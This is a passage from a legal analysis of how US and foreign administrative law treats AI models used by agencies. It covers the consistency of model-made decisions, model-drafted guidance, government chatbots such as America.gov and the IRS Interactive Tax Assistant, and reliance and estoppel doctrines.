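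Suttle and Lillis also measured ordinary variation by asking the models to decide repeatedly without any arguments, and concluded that the effect of order was well beyond this variation. Their comparison is slightly unfair to the models because they measured how often a model gave its usual answer, while the swap test compares two answers, either of which may be unusual. If a model gives its usual answer 97% of the time, two runs will disagree in about 3% to 6% of pairs, depending on whether a few cases cause most of the variation. The table includes this correction for the large commercial models at their higher reasoning settings.

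| Model | Runs giving the usual answer | Expected disagreement between two runs | Winner changed when the order was swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 3–6% | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93% | 7–13% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 8–15% | 11% |

The comparison is rough because the swap test included arguments and the repeated runs did not. It suggests that order affected Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's changes could be ordinary variation.

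The two studies measured different things, so these percentages don't show that models became much steadier between 2025 and 2026. A model that gave its usual answer 97% of the time on every question would still give both answers at least once in 20 runs on about 46% of the questions. The large commercial models did better than most of the small ones in this test, but *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) cites growing evidence that larger models are not necessarily more stable.

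Some recent models almost always give the same answer when asked the same question twice. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports an October test of five models built to make quick choices between two options. When the researchers sent the same 50 items twice, four models made the same choice every time and the fifth did so 96% of the time. The items were not legal questions, however. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) found some variation on legal documents. Gemini 3.5 Flash's repeated answers about contracts disagreed in 6 of 90 instances under one test condition and 9 of 90 under another.

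### Running each file five times

An agency can reduce random variation by running each file several times and taking the majority answer. Suppose the two airlines' identical files are borderline, and the model recommends approval in 90% of runs and refusal in 10%. If the FAA runs each file once, the chance that one airline gets an approval and the other a refusal is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%.

If the FAA runs each file five times and takes the majority result, it refuses an application only when at least three runs produce a refusal. The chance of that is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or about 0.86%. The chance that the airlines get different results is 2 × 0.0086 × 0.9914, or about 1.7%.

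Voting helps least in the closest cases. If 40% of runs recommend refusal, the airlines get different results 48% of the time with one run each and still 43% of the time with five. But a divided vote is also a sign that a case is close, so the FAA could send every file with a divided vote to an examiner. In the 90% example, about 41% of files would go to an examiner, and the five runs would almost never all recommend refusal.

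The FAA could instead make the software repeat the same random choices, so that identical files nearly always got the same result. That result would still depend on chance, and an airline whose file contained one extra comma might get a different one. Accuracy may also suffer. *Rating Roulette* (2025), a study of models that grade text, found that turning off the random draw made their ratings agree less with human judgment.

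### What voting cannot fix

Voting makes a model's usual answer more common, even when that answer is wrong. If an error about an inspection method leads the model to refuse a sound maintenance program in 90% of runs, taking the majority of five runs raises the error rate to about 99%. Airlines using that method would be treated consistently, but almost always wrongly. *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports an extreme case from genetics, in which models gave nearly identical lists of genes on every run, but some lists had no genes in common with the correct one.

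Polling several different models may not solve this either, because they can make the same mistakes. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study, pairs of models gave the same answer 70% to 79% of the time, but each model matched the real court's decision only about half the time. This may be because the models learned from similar legal texts, or because the summaries favoured one side.

Voting also doesn't help when two applicants describe the same facts differently. One airline might write that its mechanics "found and repaired four cracks" and another that its aircraft "developed four cracks, since repaired". Over five runs on each application, the model could consistently approve the first and refuse the second.

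The quality of an applicant's writing can have a similar effect. Suttle and Lillis had four models write the arguments in their experiment and assigned them to sides at random. When the large commercial models were the judges, the strongest writer beat the weakest in 66% to 79% of trials. Some of this effect is legitimate, because a judge should be open to good arguments. But an agency that wants to treat like cases alike should not let an airline win because it hired a better writer.

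The FAA can reduce these differences by having applicants enter the main facts on a standard form and by running each file through the model with the evidence in more than one order. Before adopting the model, it can rewrite a sample of old files without changing the facts and count how many results change.

### How consistent are people?

Human decision-makers do not always treat like cases alike, so the standard they set is lower than identical treatment. *Social Security Disability* (2017), a report by GAO, which audits agencies for Congress, examined appeals that the Social Security Administration's judges decided from 2007 to 2015. It estimated how often a judge would grant a typical claim, holding constant factors such as age, impairment and hearing office. The rate was 42% for a judge stricter than 95% of colleagues and 88% for one more generous than 95% of them. If these two judges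 heard the same 100 typical claims, they would disagree on at least 46. The agency assigns cases to judges at random, so the gap probably reflects differences between the judges, although GAO had no data on how severe each claimant's impairment was.

The differences between asylum judges are even larger. TRAC, a nonprofit research project that analyses government data, covers six years of decisions in *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025). In San Francisco, one judge granted asylum in 4.8% of cases and another in 97.1%. In New York, grant rates ranged from 2.6% to 92.4%. In 2007, TRAC found a similar gap in New York, where denial rates ranged from 9.5% to 91.6%. These are raw rates, so they partly reflect differences in the judges' caseloads, including where applicants came from and whether they had lawyers.

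The 18% chance of different results applies to one kind of borderline file, while the court figures compare judges at or near the extremes, so these figures don't show that the model is more consistent. GAO estimated a gap of 20 points between judges at the 25th and 75th percentiles. A fair comparison would test people and models on the same case.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The four versions of the case varied whether precedent supported the conviction and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic. Sympathy should not have affected the result. When precedent supported the conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while only 40% of the judges did. The judges never mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. The 40% figure is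 imprecise because the 31 judges were divided among the four versions. GPT-4o also worked from summaries of the longest documents. But the same model gave inconsistent answers to 43% of Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's questions, so its consistency seems to depend heavily on how clearly the law points to an answer.

An agency can use such comparisons to argue that adopting a model was reasonable, but they don't explain why the agency refused one of two identical applications. Social Security officials told GAO that different judges can reach different conclusions on similar facts because they have decisional independence, which protects claimants from pressure on judges. This usual excuse for human variation doesn't apply to a model, which has no such independence to protect. The agency can also measure a model's variation before the model decides any real case by running the same file 20 times.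 It couldn't test a judge this way because the judge would remember the file.

### Can decisions be too uniform?

Kieffaber et al. (2025) argue in *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead* that a judge's highest aim is consistency that people can amend. They are promoting their own program, which they say gave perfectly consistent answers in a small version of Choi's test. If they are right about the aim, an agency should want a model that never varies.

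Asylum decisions have recently become more alike, but that does not show that they have become more accurate. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that judges denied 94% of the asylum cases they decided in June 2026. If two judges heard the same cases and each denied 94% of them, they would agree on at least 88%. The denial rate rose after 279 judges were fired or resigned over two fiscal years, and many of the judges who stayed also became stricter.

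The law allows agencies to settle some questions with uniform rules. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld guidelines that Social Security uses to decide whether jobs exist for people of a given age, education, work experience and physical ability. The statute requires individual decisions, but the Court held that the agency could settle a general question about the job market with one rule for everyone. Claimants could still show that the guidelines did not fit them. In *Sullivan v. Zebley* (1990), the Court rejected the agency's rules for disabled children. Adults whose conditions were not on the agency's list of impairments could get an individual assessment, but children could not, and the Court held that the statute required one for children too.

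Giving identical files the same answer breaches no duty. But a model may also give the same answer to files that differ in a way the statute makes relevant. A model that decides disability claims might learn that claims for back pain from people under 40 usually fail, and reject one from a 35-year-old whose scans show an unusually severe injury. A human judge might make the same mistake, but other judges would not necessarily repeat it. If every claim goes through one model, everyone in the same position may lose.

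Relying on one model can also settle a question that the law left open. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) warns against assuming that a disputed legal term has one correct meaning for a model to find. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared how three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. Where the grading rules gave no guidance, the examiners split between two coherent readings, but 22 of the models matched or came close to the majority's reading. If "an equivalent level of safety" has two reasonable readings, a model could similarly apply one of them to every airline without anyone at the FAA having chosen it.

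The FAA can choose a reading itself and put it in the model's instructions. It can also let applicants ask an examiner to consider facts the model may have missed, and let the examiner depart from the model's answer with reasons. Its tests should check that the result stays the same when staff reword a file, and that it usually changes when they replace four repaired cracks with four unrepaired ones.

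## Guidance written or spoken by a model

Once the FAA decides what "an equivalent level of safety" means, it will probably tell airlines in a circular or a letter, because a new regulation could take months or years. A model can draft that circular in minutes, and a chatbot can explain the law to thousands of people a day without anyone at the agency seeing its replies. The circular and the chatbot's replies are both guidance and lack the force of law, but people who can't afford a lawyer often have little else to rely on.

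### Why guidance needs no public comment

An interpretive rule states what an agency thinks an existing statute or regulation means. One example is the FAA's position, described earlier, that training landings do not count toward inspection intervals. A policy statement announces how an agency plans to use its discretion, as when the FAA tells airlines that its inspectors will visit operators of older aircraft first. The APA exempts both from notice and comment.

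The exemption from notice and comment assumes that interpretive rules and policy statements don't add to anyone's legal duties. To penalise an airline, the FAA has to show that the airline broke a statute or regulation, and the airline can argue that the FAA has misread that law. Requiring a comment period for every explanation would also discourage agencies from explaining the law at all. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an agency may also reverse an interpretive rule without inviting comments, since it did not need to invite them to issue the rule.

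### When guidance becomes a binding rule

An agency could abuse this exemption by labelling a new obligation "guidance", so courts don't rely on the label. Under the D.C. Circuit's test for interpretive rules in *American Mining Congress v. Mine Safety and Health Administration* (1993), a statement needs public comment if the agency would have no adequate legal basis for enforcement without it, if the agency published it in the Code of Federal Regulations or expressly used its lawmaking power, or if the statement effectively amends an earlier regulation.

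Numbers in agency guidance often cause legal problems. A Department of Agriculture regulation required "structurally sound" enclosures for animals, and an internal memo told inspectors that dangerous animals needed a fence eight feet high. The department penalised a dealer in big cats whose fence was six feet high. In *Hoctor v. Department of Agriculture* (1996), a federal appeals court held that the department should have taken public comments on the eight-foot requirement, because nobody could derive that number from the words "structurally sound".

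For policy statements, courts ask whether the agency has really kept its discretion. In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), the D.C. Circuit set aside EPA guidance on how closely factories must monitor their emissions under air pollution permits. The document ended with a standard disclaimer that it was only guidance, but the court considered it binding in practice because EPA officials treated it as controlling and the states that issued the permits had to follow it.

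A model could easily turn guidance into a rule by accident. Suppose a regulation requires airlines to inspect a part "at safe intervals", and an official asks a model for a circular that makes this clearer. The model might write that airlines "must inspect every 500 flights". If inspectors enforce that sentence, it has the same defect as the eight-foot fence. An agency lawyer should therefore trace every "must" and every number in the draft to a statute or regulation, and rewrite any that have no source as suggestions.

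### When a court will hear a challenge

People can usually challenge guidance directly only if it is "final agency action". Under *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the action must complete the agency's decision-making and must determine rights or obligations or have other legal consequences. Guidance often fails this test even when it influences what people do.

Advice from staff is especially hard to challenge in court. In 2016, staff at the Federal Trade Commission wrote that telemarketing calls made with prerecorded clips counted as robocalls, reversing a 2009 staff letter. An industry group sued, and in *Soundboard Association v. FTC* (2018) the D.C. Circuit held that the 2016 letter was not final, because the commissioners had not adopted it and could still take a different view. A chatbot's reply is even further from a decision by the head of an agency, so someone who disagrees with it will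 usually have to wait to sue until the agency acts on the same view.

### How much weight courts give guidance

Guidance that a court agrees to review may still influence the judge. The rules for this influence depend on whether the agency is interpreting a statute or its own regulation.

The leading case on deference to an agency's reading of its own regulation is *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), a veteran's dispute over backdated disability benefits. A court defers only if the regulation is still genuinely ambiguous after the judge has tried every ordinary method of interpretation, and only if the agency's reading is reasonable. The reading must also be the agency's official position, draw on its expertise and reflect its "fair and considered judgment".

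In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means rather than defer to an agency's reading. The decision overruled *Chevron* (1984), which had required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges may still find an agency's view persuasive under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), depending on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how well it reasoned and whether it has been consistent.

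### Is a model's interpretation the agency's view?

Suppose a model drafts a letter interpreting the word "landing" in an FAA regulation, and the agency's chief counsel signs and publishes it without checking the reasoning. The letter would probably still count as the FAA's official position, because that status depends on who issued it and in what form. In *Kisor*, the Court noted that it had once deferred to staff memos because the agency had published them in the Federal Register, even though the head of the agency had never approved them.

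The letter is weaker on expertise. FAA engineers may know that training landings strain the landing gear as much as ordinary ones do, and a court has reason to respect an interpretation based on that knowledge. A judge who has a dictionary and a good law clerk gains nothing from a model's analysis of the word "landing".

Considered judgment is the least certain requirement. Courts have mainly used it to reject interpretations that an agency adopted for a lawsuit or imposed without warning on people who had relied on an earlier one. A letter that nobody at the agency read fits neither description, but an airline could argue that somebody there has to consider the interpretation, much as Ascher and Lewis argue about rules. The airline would have the usual difficulty proving that nobody did.

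*Skidmore*'s reliance on thoroughness has a similar weakness. A letter's apparent thoroughness no longer shows that lawyers studied the question, just as a detailed reply no longer shows that staff considered a comment. A judge can still assess the quality of the argument, whoever wrote it, as with a lawyer's brief. After *Loper Bright*, a model-written reading of a statute therefore deserves about as much weight as its argument justifies.

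### How Blank and Osofsky studied official chatbots

Most people never read a chief counsel's letter but ask their questions on an agency's website, where the reply increasingly comes from software. Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, two tax law professors, have studied this practice most closely. *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance*, a chapter of their book *Automated Agencies* (Blank and Osofsky 2025), describes the research they did from 2019 to 2023 on the automated guidance of every federal agency. They concentrated on Emma, which answers immigration questions for US Citizenship and Immigration Services, and the Interactive Tax Assistant, which answers tax questions for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

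For an earlier article, also called *Automated Agencies*, Blank and Osofsky (2023) put ordinary people's questions to the tools and compared the answers with statutes, regulations and court decisions. In the fall of 2021, they also held ten interviews with officials who ran or supported such tools. They could get interviews only at agencies whose tools were already well developed and at the General Services Administration, which helps other agencies build them.

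The tools often gave correct answers to simple questions, such as when a tax return is due. On harder questions, they could present unsettled law as clear or leave out exceptions. Blank and Osofsky (2025) call this "simplexity", which they define in *Simplexity* as clear and simple explanations that neither point out the law's complexity nor reduce it by changing the law.

In one example, a car salesman uses the Interactive Tax Assistant to find out whether the cost of a Master of Business Administration (MBA) degree is tax deductible. He answers "no" to a question about whether his job requires the degree, answers a few more questions and gets the result that he can deduct the cost. But the IRS has often challenged such deductions in court, winning some cases and losing others. The tool's yes-or-no questions do not cover his reasons for taking the degree, which might affect the result. Since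 2018, Congress has barred most employees from deducting such costs, so the question now matters mainly to the self-employed.

The tool can also mislead people to their disadvantage. Parents whose daughter has a swimming scholarship might enter that she must compete and attend fundraising events in return. The tool then treats the scholarship as taxable payment for services. Under a 1977 IRS ruling, an athletic scholarship is not taxable if the student keeps it when injury or illness prevents her from competing, but none of the tool's questions cover this.

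Emma's answers could be too narrow. When Blank and Osofsky asked whether permanent residents could leave the country for eight months, Emma replied that trips of less than a year usually do not affect permanent residence. It did not mention, as a lawyer probably would have, that an absence of more than six months can interrupt the continuous residence that an applicant needs for citizenship.

Officials were confident in their tools. One told Blank and Osofsky that "none of the content itself could ever be inaccurate", because the agency had approved all of it. Some also doubted that users relied on the answers. Agencies mostly measured success by user satisfaction and by how often a tool gave an answer. None published an archive of earlier answers.

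The study shows how these errors arise but not how common they are. UNC School of Law's *Automated Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain* (2025) uses a 10% error rate only to illustrate how many people even a modest rate would affect. The IRS alone receives tens of millions of automated inquiries a year, so a 10% error rate would mean millions of wrong answers.

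### Prewritten and generated answers

All the tools that Blank and Osofsky studied gave prewritten answers rather than composing their own. The Interactive Tax Assistant is a decision tree in which each click leads to another question or a stored answer. Emma uses AI to identify the topic of a typed question, then displays text that staff wrote earlier. Lawsky's *The Automated Legal Guidance Effect* describes such tools as splitting up an agency's existing publications and showing users the relevant parts. This helps explain the officials' confidence, since they thought each piece was accurate even if it did not fit the user's situation.

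A generative chatbot composes a new reply to each question. Typically, the software first searches a collection of official documents for relevant passages, and a language model then writes an answer using the question and those passages. The chatbot can deal with details that no decision tree covers, and it could ask the parents what happens to the scholarship if their daughter is injured. But it may also misread a passage or invent a condition. If the official pages already simplify the rules, the model will be summarising that simplified version.

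The main legal difference between prewritten and generated answers is that staff can approve a prewritten answer before anyone sees it. The Interactive Tax Assistant had 55 topics in January 2021, few enough for lawyers to check every possible result. Lawyers can test a generative chatbot on sample questions, but they can't approve replies it hasn't generated yet, and the next user may get a different reply from the one they tested.

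Even prewritten text does not guarantee legal review. Officials told Blank and Osofsky in 2021 that content generally went through agency lawyers or another central clearance process. But their paper, *Automating Federal Agencies*, also reports that lawyers were not always involved in developing or assessing the guidance.

### Who uses generative chatbots in late 2026

Blank and Osofsky reported in 2025 that no federal agency was yet using generative AI to answer the public. In *The Brave New World of Automated Agency Guidance*, Zelenak thought there was practically no chance that an agency would do so with the technology of the time, because a hallucinated answer could go viral and humiliate the agency.

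The White House launched such a chatbot, America.gov, on September 29, 2026. It uses Google's AI and more than 29,000 official sources to answer questions about benefits, fees, deadlines and eligibility, according to *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026). Users can also upload letters from agencies and ask about them. The site advises people to double-check important information. It can't yet submit forms, but the government plans to add applications and renewals in 2027. *White House launches AI-powered 'America.gov' digital front door* (Robles, 2026) reports that an executive order requires agencies to integrate many of their services with the site.

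The launch caused some of the embarrassment Zelenak had predicted. Weissert (2026) reports in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* that several early answers contradicted the president. While Trump was still speaking at the launch, the site began declining to answer "political questions", including one about the 2020 election that it had answered earlier. Lotz (2026) reports in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* that the next day some users still got answers to such questions and others got refusals. If answers about benefits can change as quickly, a user may need a copy to prove what the site told them.

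Other agencies are also introducing AI chatbots. In October 2026, the Office of Personnel Management released a test version of a chatbot that answers questions about federal workforce data, not the law. FedScoop's *OPM launches beta AI chatbot for federal workforce data* (2026) describes plans to connect it to America.gov. The Department of Veterans Affairs launched an AI helpdesk chatbot in August (Will, 2026, *VA launches AI helpdesk chatbot, with plans for expansion later this year*). By November, the department was working with America.gov on how AI tools use its website (Dille, 2026, *VA plans further VA.gov updates as it looks to expand AI integration*).

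Good measurements of accuracy are scarce. In *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), the Treasury's tax inspector general (TIGTA) examined the IRS chatbot that gives preprogrammed replies to people who owe tax or have not filed a return, and found that the IRS had never assessed its accuracy. The auditors identified 29 replies, and 44 keywords or questions, for which the chatbot gave too little information or did not recognise what the user had typed, but they did not calculate an error rate.

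The British government launched a chatbot in its GOV.UK app in May 2026 (Government Digital Service, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*, 2026). The service describes the chatbot's accuracy as "beating industry standards", according to Biometric Update's *chatbots to assume active role in government operations*, but it is assessing its own product. In trials of a Canadian chatbot based on GPT-4.1, experts evaluated 30% of 7,851 questions (Government of Canada, 2025), a kind of testing the IRS had not done.

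### A wrong answer about a deduction

Suppose the IRS introduces a generative chatbot. A self-employed photographer describes their business and asks whether they can deduct the tuition for an MBA. The chatbot's answer is yes. They deduct $20,000, which saves $4,800 in income tax at a 24% rate. The IRS later denies the deduction because the degree qualifies them for a new line of work. It demands the $4,800 with interest, plus a 20% negligence penalty of $960.

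The photographer's most obvious argument is estoppel, which can stop someone from going back on a statement that another person reasonably relied on. The argument often succeeds against private companies. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

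Estoppel rarely works against the US government. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), a government agent had assured farmers in Idaho that insurance would cover their whole wheat crop, but a published regulation excluded most of it because they had reseeded the land. After drought destroyed the crop, the Supreme Court held that the government did not have to pay, because the agent could not change the regulation and the farmers bore the risk of bad advice. Justice Jackson argued in dissent that farmers could not reasonably be expected to keep up with the Federal Register.

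The Court went further in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Charles Richmond, a retired welder with a disability pension, asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing it. The office gave him an outdated rule, so he earned too much and lost six months of benefits, worth $3,993. The Court refused to restore them. Under the Constitution, the Treasury can pay out money only as Congress has authorised, and an employee's mistake cannot authorise a payment. The Court did not rule out estoppel in every case, but it noted that it had reversed every estoppel ruling against the government that it had reviewed.

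*Richmond* does not quite cover the photographer, who wants to keep money rather than collect it from the Treasury. But *Merrill* still applies, because a chatbot can't change the tax code, just as a crop insurance agent can't change a regulation. The photographer will almost certainly owe the $4,800 if the deduction was unlawful.

The photographer has a better chance of avoiding the penalty. Section 6404(f) of the tax code requires the IRS to cancel a penalty caused by its own wrong advice if the taxpayer asked in writing, gave accurate information and reasonably relied on a written answer. A typed conversation seems to qualify. However, the advice must come from "an officer or employee" of the IRS, and a chatbot is neither. The photographer could reply that IRS employees chose and configured the chatbot, much as Judge McMahon treated ChatGPT as the government's instrument in the humanities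 grants case. A court that reads statutes closely may not accept that argument. If the photographer had used America.gov instead, the IRS could add that the advice did not come from the IRS. Blank and Osofsky report that the IRS already displays a notice about the limits of this protection with the Interactive Tax Assistant's answers.

The tax code also excuses many penalties if the taxpayer had "reasonable cause" and acted in good faith. This defence depends largely on how hard the taxpayer tried to get the tax right, and asking the IRS is good evidence of trying. It has no fixed list of acceptable authorities, unlike a separate defence called "reasonable basis", whose list excludes chatbots. Zelenak, summarising the book, therefore goes too far in writing that taxpayers cannot use informal guidance even to avoid penalties. In 2021, the IRS announced that people who reasonably relied in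 good faith on its published answers to frequently asked questions would not owe penalties that allow the reasonable-cause defence. The announcement did not cover chatbots, but the photographer could argue for the same treatment.

The last argument is fair notice, the principle that the government may not punish people who had no fair warning that their conduct was unlawful. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the D.C. Circuit accepted the EPA's reading of its rules on toxic waste but cancelled the company's fine because the rules had not made that reading clear. The photographer could similarly owe the tax but not the penalty. The IRS would respond that the tax code and its regulations are public, but this response is weaker for MBA tuition than for most deductions because the case law is divided and the agency's own chatbot gave the wrong answer.

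The photographer needs a record of the conversation for any of these defences. In *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984), the Supreme Court thought it unreasonable to rely on advice that was only oral, partly because writing makes an adviser "reflect about the nature of the advice". A chatbot produces written advice without anyone reflecting on it.

### One answer for 50,000 people

Now suppose the chatbot tells 50,000 people that a self-employed person may deduct the cost of an MBA only if a client's contract requires the degree. No statute or regulation contains this condition, but IRS auditors adopt it and deny the deduction to anyone without such a contract.

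The number is realistic, since the Interactive Tax Assistant receives more than 2.5 million visits in a typical year. Staff have followed such tools before. In 2008, the IRS gave employees who answered the phones an internal version. They typed in a caller's details and read out the result, which made their answers more consistent.

The 50,000 replies would not amount to a binding rule by themselves. Even a statement about one person can be a rule under the APA, so the number of recipients matters less than what auditors do. If auditors examine each taxpayer's reasons for taking the degree, the reply is at most mistaken guidance. If they automatically deny the deduction, they are treating the contract requirement as binding, as EPA officials did in *Appalachian Power*. The requirement also resembles the eight-foot fence because nobody could derive it from the existing law, so the IRS should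 have invited comments.

The IRS's best defence is that nobody at the agency adopted the condition. That defence would fail if the chatbot's answer was prewritten, because staff had approved the text. It might succeed if the chatbot generated the answer and auditors ignored it. But once auditors apply the condition to thousands of returns, the IRS has adopted it in practice, even if the chatbot was the first to state it.

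The condition may also be unlawful because the IRS did not publish it. The APA requires agencies to publish interpretations of general applicability in the Federal Register, and an agency may not use an unpublished one against a person who had no actual notice of it. In *Morton v. Ruiz* (1974), the Bureau of Indian Affairs had relied on a restriction in an internal manual to refuse assistance to a couple who lived 15 miles from their reservation. The Supreme Court held that the unpublished restriction could not defeat their claim. Taxpayers who never used the chatbot could make the same argument. The 50,000 who received the reply might not be able to, because they knew about the condition. They could still object that the IRS had skipped public comment.

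Taxpayers would usually have to raise these objections after the IRS had denied a deduction, because a federal statute bars most lawsuits to block tax collection. Such objections can succeed, as in *Green Valley Investors v. Commissioner* (2022), where the Tax Court set aside an IRS notice about land conservation deals because the agency had issued it without public comment. But the IRS had published that notice, while taxpayers would have to discover that auditors were applying the contract requirement to everyone before they could challenge it.

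If an IRS chatbot's reply were too generous to taxpayers and auditors followed it, hardly anyone would have a reason to sue. A dispute would arise only if the IRS later took a different view. Even then, the chatbot's reply probably would not count as an earlier position, since courts have not settled whether more formal guidance does.

### What reformers propose

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), an independent agency that advises other agencies on procedure, commissioned part of Blank and Osofsky's research and adopted 20 recommendations in June 2022. ACUS's *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022) advises agencies to let users obtain a dated written record of their conversations, to warn them when the law is unsettled, to offer help from a person, and to keep a public archive of changes to a tool's content. It also advises agencies to announce prominently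 if they reserve the right to depart from a tool's answer, including when they impose penalties.

These recommendations suit prewritten tools best. ACUS recommends that agencies publish all of a tool's programmed questions and responses, but a generative chatbot has no such list. It also recommends that agencies publish how the learning works in tools that "learn to provide different answers" over time, but most commercial language models do not learn during ordinary use. An agency could serve the purpose of both recommendations by publishing the chatbot's instructions, its collection of sources, and the results of tests on standard questions. Lawsky recommends that agencies publish the code and outputs of their current tools, with a record of every change. An agency that rents a commercial model could do this for its own instructions and sources but not for the model.

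ACUS was more cautious about reliance, asking agencies only to consider whether good-faith reliance should be a defence against penalties. Blank and Osofsky proposed that an agency also be bound by statements it makes to every user in the same words, such as Emma's answer about travel. If an answer depends on facts the user supplies, they would protect the user from penalties but not bind the agency, because people could enter false facts to get the answer they want. ACUS did not adopt the proposal, according to UNC School of Law. ACUS returned to reliance in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2024), with advice on guidance that agencies give to individuals.

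Blank and Osofsky would bind agencies only to statements that do not conflict with formal law. This avoids a conflict with *Merrill* and *Richmond*, but also means the rule would not help someone who got a plainly wrong answer from a chatbot. Their distinction also fails for generative chatbots, because every answer depends on what the user typed. Protection from penalties is the part of the proposal that still works. It would cost the government little, since the photographer would still pay the tax and interest.

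The main objection to that protection is that people could keep asking until they got the answer they wanted. If a chatbot wrongly approves a deduction in 10% of its replies, someone who asks ten times has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one wrong approval. The agency could require users to sign in before they receive a record that protects them. It could also use the saved conversation to check whether they had described their situation honestly. America.gov does not require an account, which protects privacy but makes repeated attempts harder to detect.

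Agencies are likely to prefer disclaimers because they are cheaper. One answer on America.gov, about whether Trump could run again in 2028, ended with "I am not giving legal advice." Lawsky doubts that such warnings work. People have treated conversational programs as if the programs understood them since the 1960s, when users of a simple program called ELIZA confided in it even though they knew it was a machine. She also suspects that users most like the simplest and chattiest answers, so an agency that judges its chatbot by satisfaction surveys may reward answers that oversimplify the law. Blank and Osofsky want lawyers to test the answers against the law instead.

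Longer and more careful answers have drawbacks too. Officials told Blank and Osofsky that users do not read much, and a reply that lists every exception may help nobody. Agencies might also withdraw their chatbots if courts or Congress made them pay for every mistake, and people would then ask private ones. In April 2025, Zelenak looked for the income threshold at which a business must send a contractor a 1099 tax form. The Interactive Tax Assistant did not cover the question, but the free version of ChatGPT answered it correctly. However, someone who relies on a private chatbot's wrong answer can't even argue that the government misled them.

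## How other legal systems treat machine-written reasons

Courts outside the United States have already ruled on some of these questions, mostly in disputes about one person's tax bill, credit score or visa. The software was usually something simpler than a language model, such as a letter template or a scoring formula, but the courts still had to determine what counts as an official decision and what an explanation of it must contain.

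### Does a decision need a mind?

In late 2014, Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, of which about $335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. An official, Ian Celantano, spoke to both men, typed details into a template for bulk letters and had the resulting letter sent without reading it. In the letter, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43, which it said included interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. In 2016, the office cancelled only a very small part of the interest and held him liable for the rest.

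Celantano testified that he had never decided to cancel the interest and did not know how the sentence about it had got into the letter. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) recounts that the trial judge ruled for the tax office, partly because he did not think the letter announced a decision about interest. On appeal, in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges thought the natural reading of the letter was Pintarich's, that the payment would settle the whole debt. Two of them still ruled against him because, in their view, a decision generally involves "reaching a conclusion on a matter as a result of a mental process", followed by an outward act that makes the conclusion final. The letter was an outward act, but nobody had reached a conclusion about the interest. The two judges accepted that this might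 seem unfair, but thought such a situation was unlikely to arise very often.

Justice Kerr dissented. He asked whether an authorised official, doing his normal job, had produced something that the world would understand as a decision. He thought the office could not have disowned a letter if Celantano had dictated it, got it back with a mistake and signed it unread. He also noted that Australian departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk, so the expectation that a decision involves a human mental process might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". The High Court declined to hear a further appeal in October 2018 (Campbell 2018, *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*).

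Kerr also doubted that such cases would stay rare, and language models are a reason to share that doubt. A template occasionally inserts the wrong sentence, but a model composes the whole letter, so an official who doesn't read it can't know which sentences go beyond what the official intended.

In *Pintarich*, requiring human thought for a decision helped the agency, whereas in the US debate it is usually people challenging agencies who argue for that requirement. Suppose Australia's aviation regulator has a model write a letter that lets an airline inspect a part every 1,000 flights, when the official who sent it meant 500. The regulator could cite *Pintarich* to disown the letter, even if the airline had already changed its maintenance schedule. It would need evidence, such as the official's testimony, that nobody had chosen 1,000. The same reasoning might help an airline that received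 a refusal, because if nobody considered its application, the regulator has arguably not decided it yet. But the majority offered its definition of a decision only as a general statement that might not fit every issue.

The law is less clear when an official glances at a model's recommendation and clicks "approve", since that involves some mental process. The trial judge thought the decision-maker had to consider the application and the reasons given for it, and a click would not meet that standard. The AUSPUBLAW essay on machine-generated reasons discusses whether thinking is a duty that officials cannot delegate. It also cites law professor Adam Samaha, who defends some rubber-stamping as a way to get good decisions without using too many resources.

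A legislature can pass a law that treats a computer's decision as the agency's own. Kerr pointed to a 2011 Australian law on business names that does this. Without such a law, an agency takes a legal risk. Solicitors Journal's *AI and public law* warns that a court might find unlawful delegation if a computer seems to have made a decision that British law entrusts to an official.

### Must the agency give reasons at all?

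Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state the reasons they are based on, and Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights makes reasons for administrative decisions part of a right to good administration. Both provisions apply to the EU's own institutions, while national authorities mostly follow their own country's rules.

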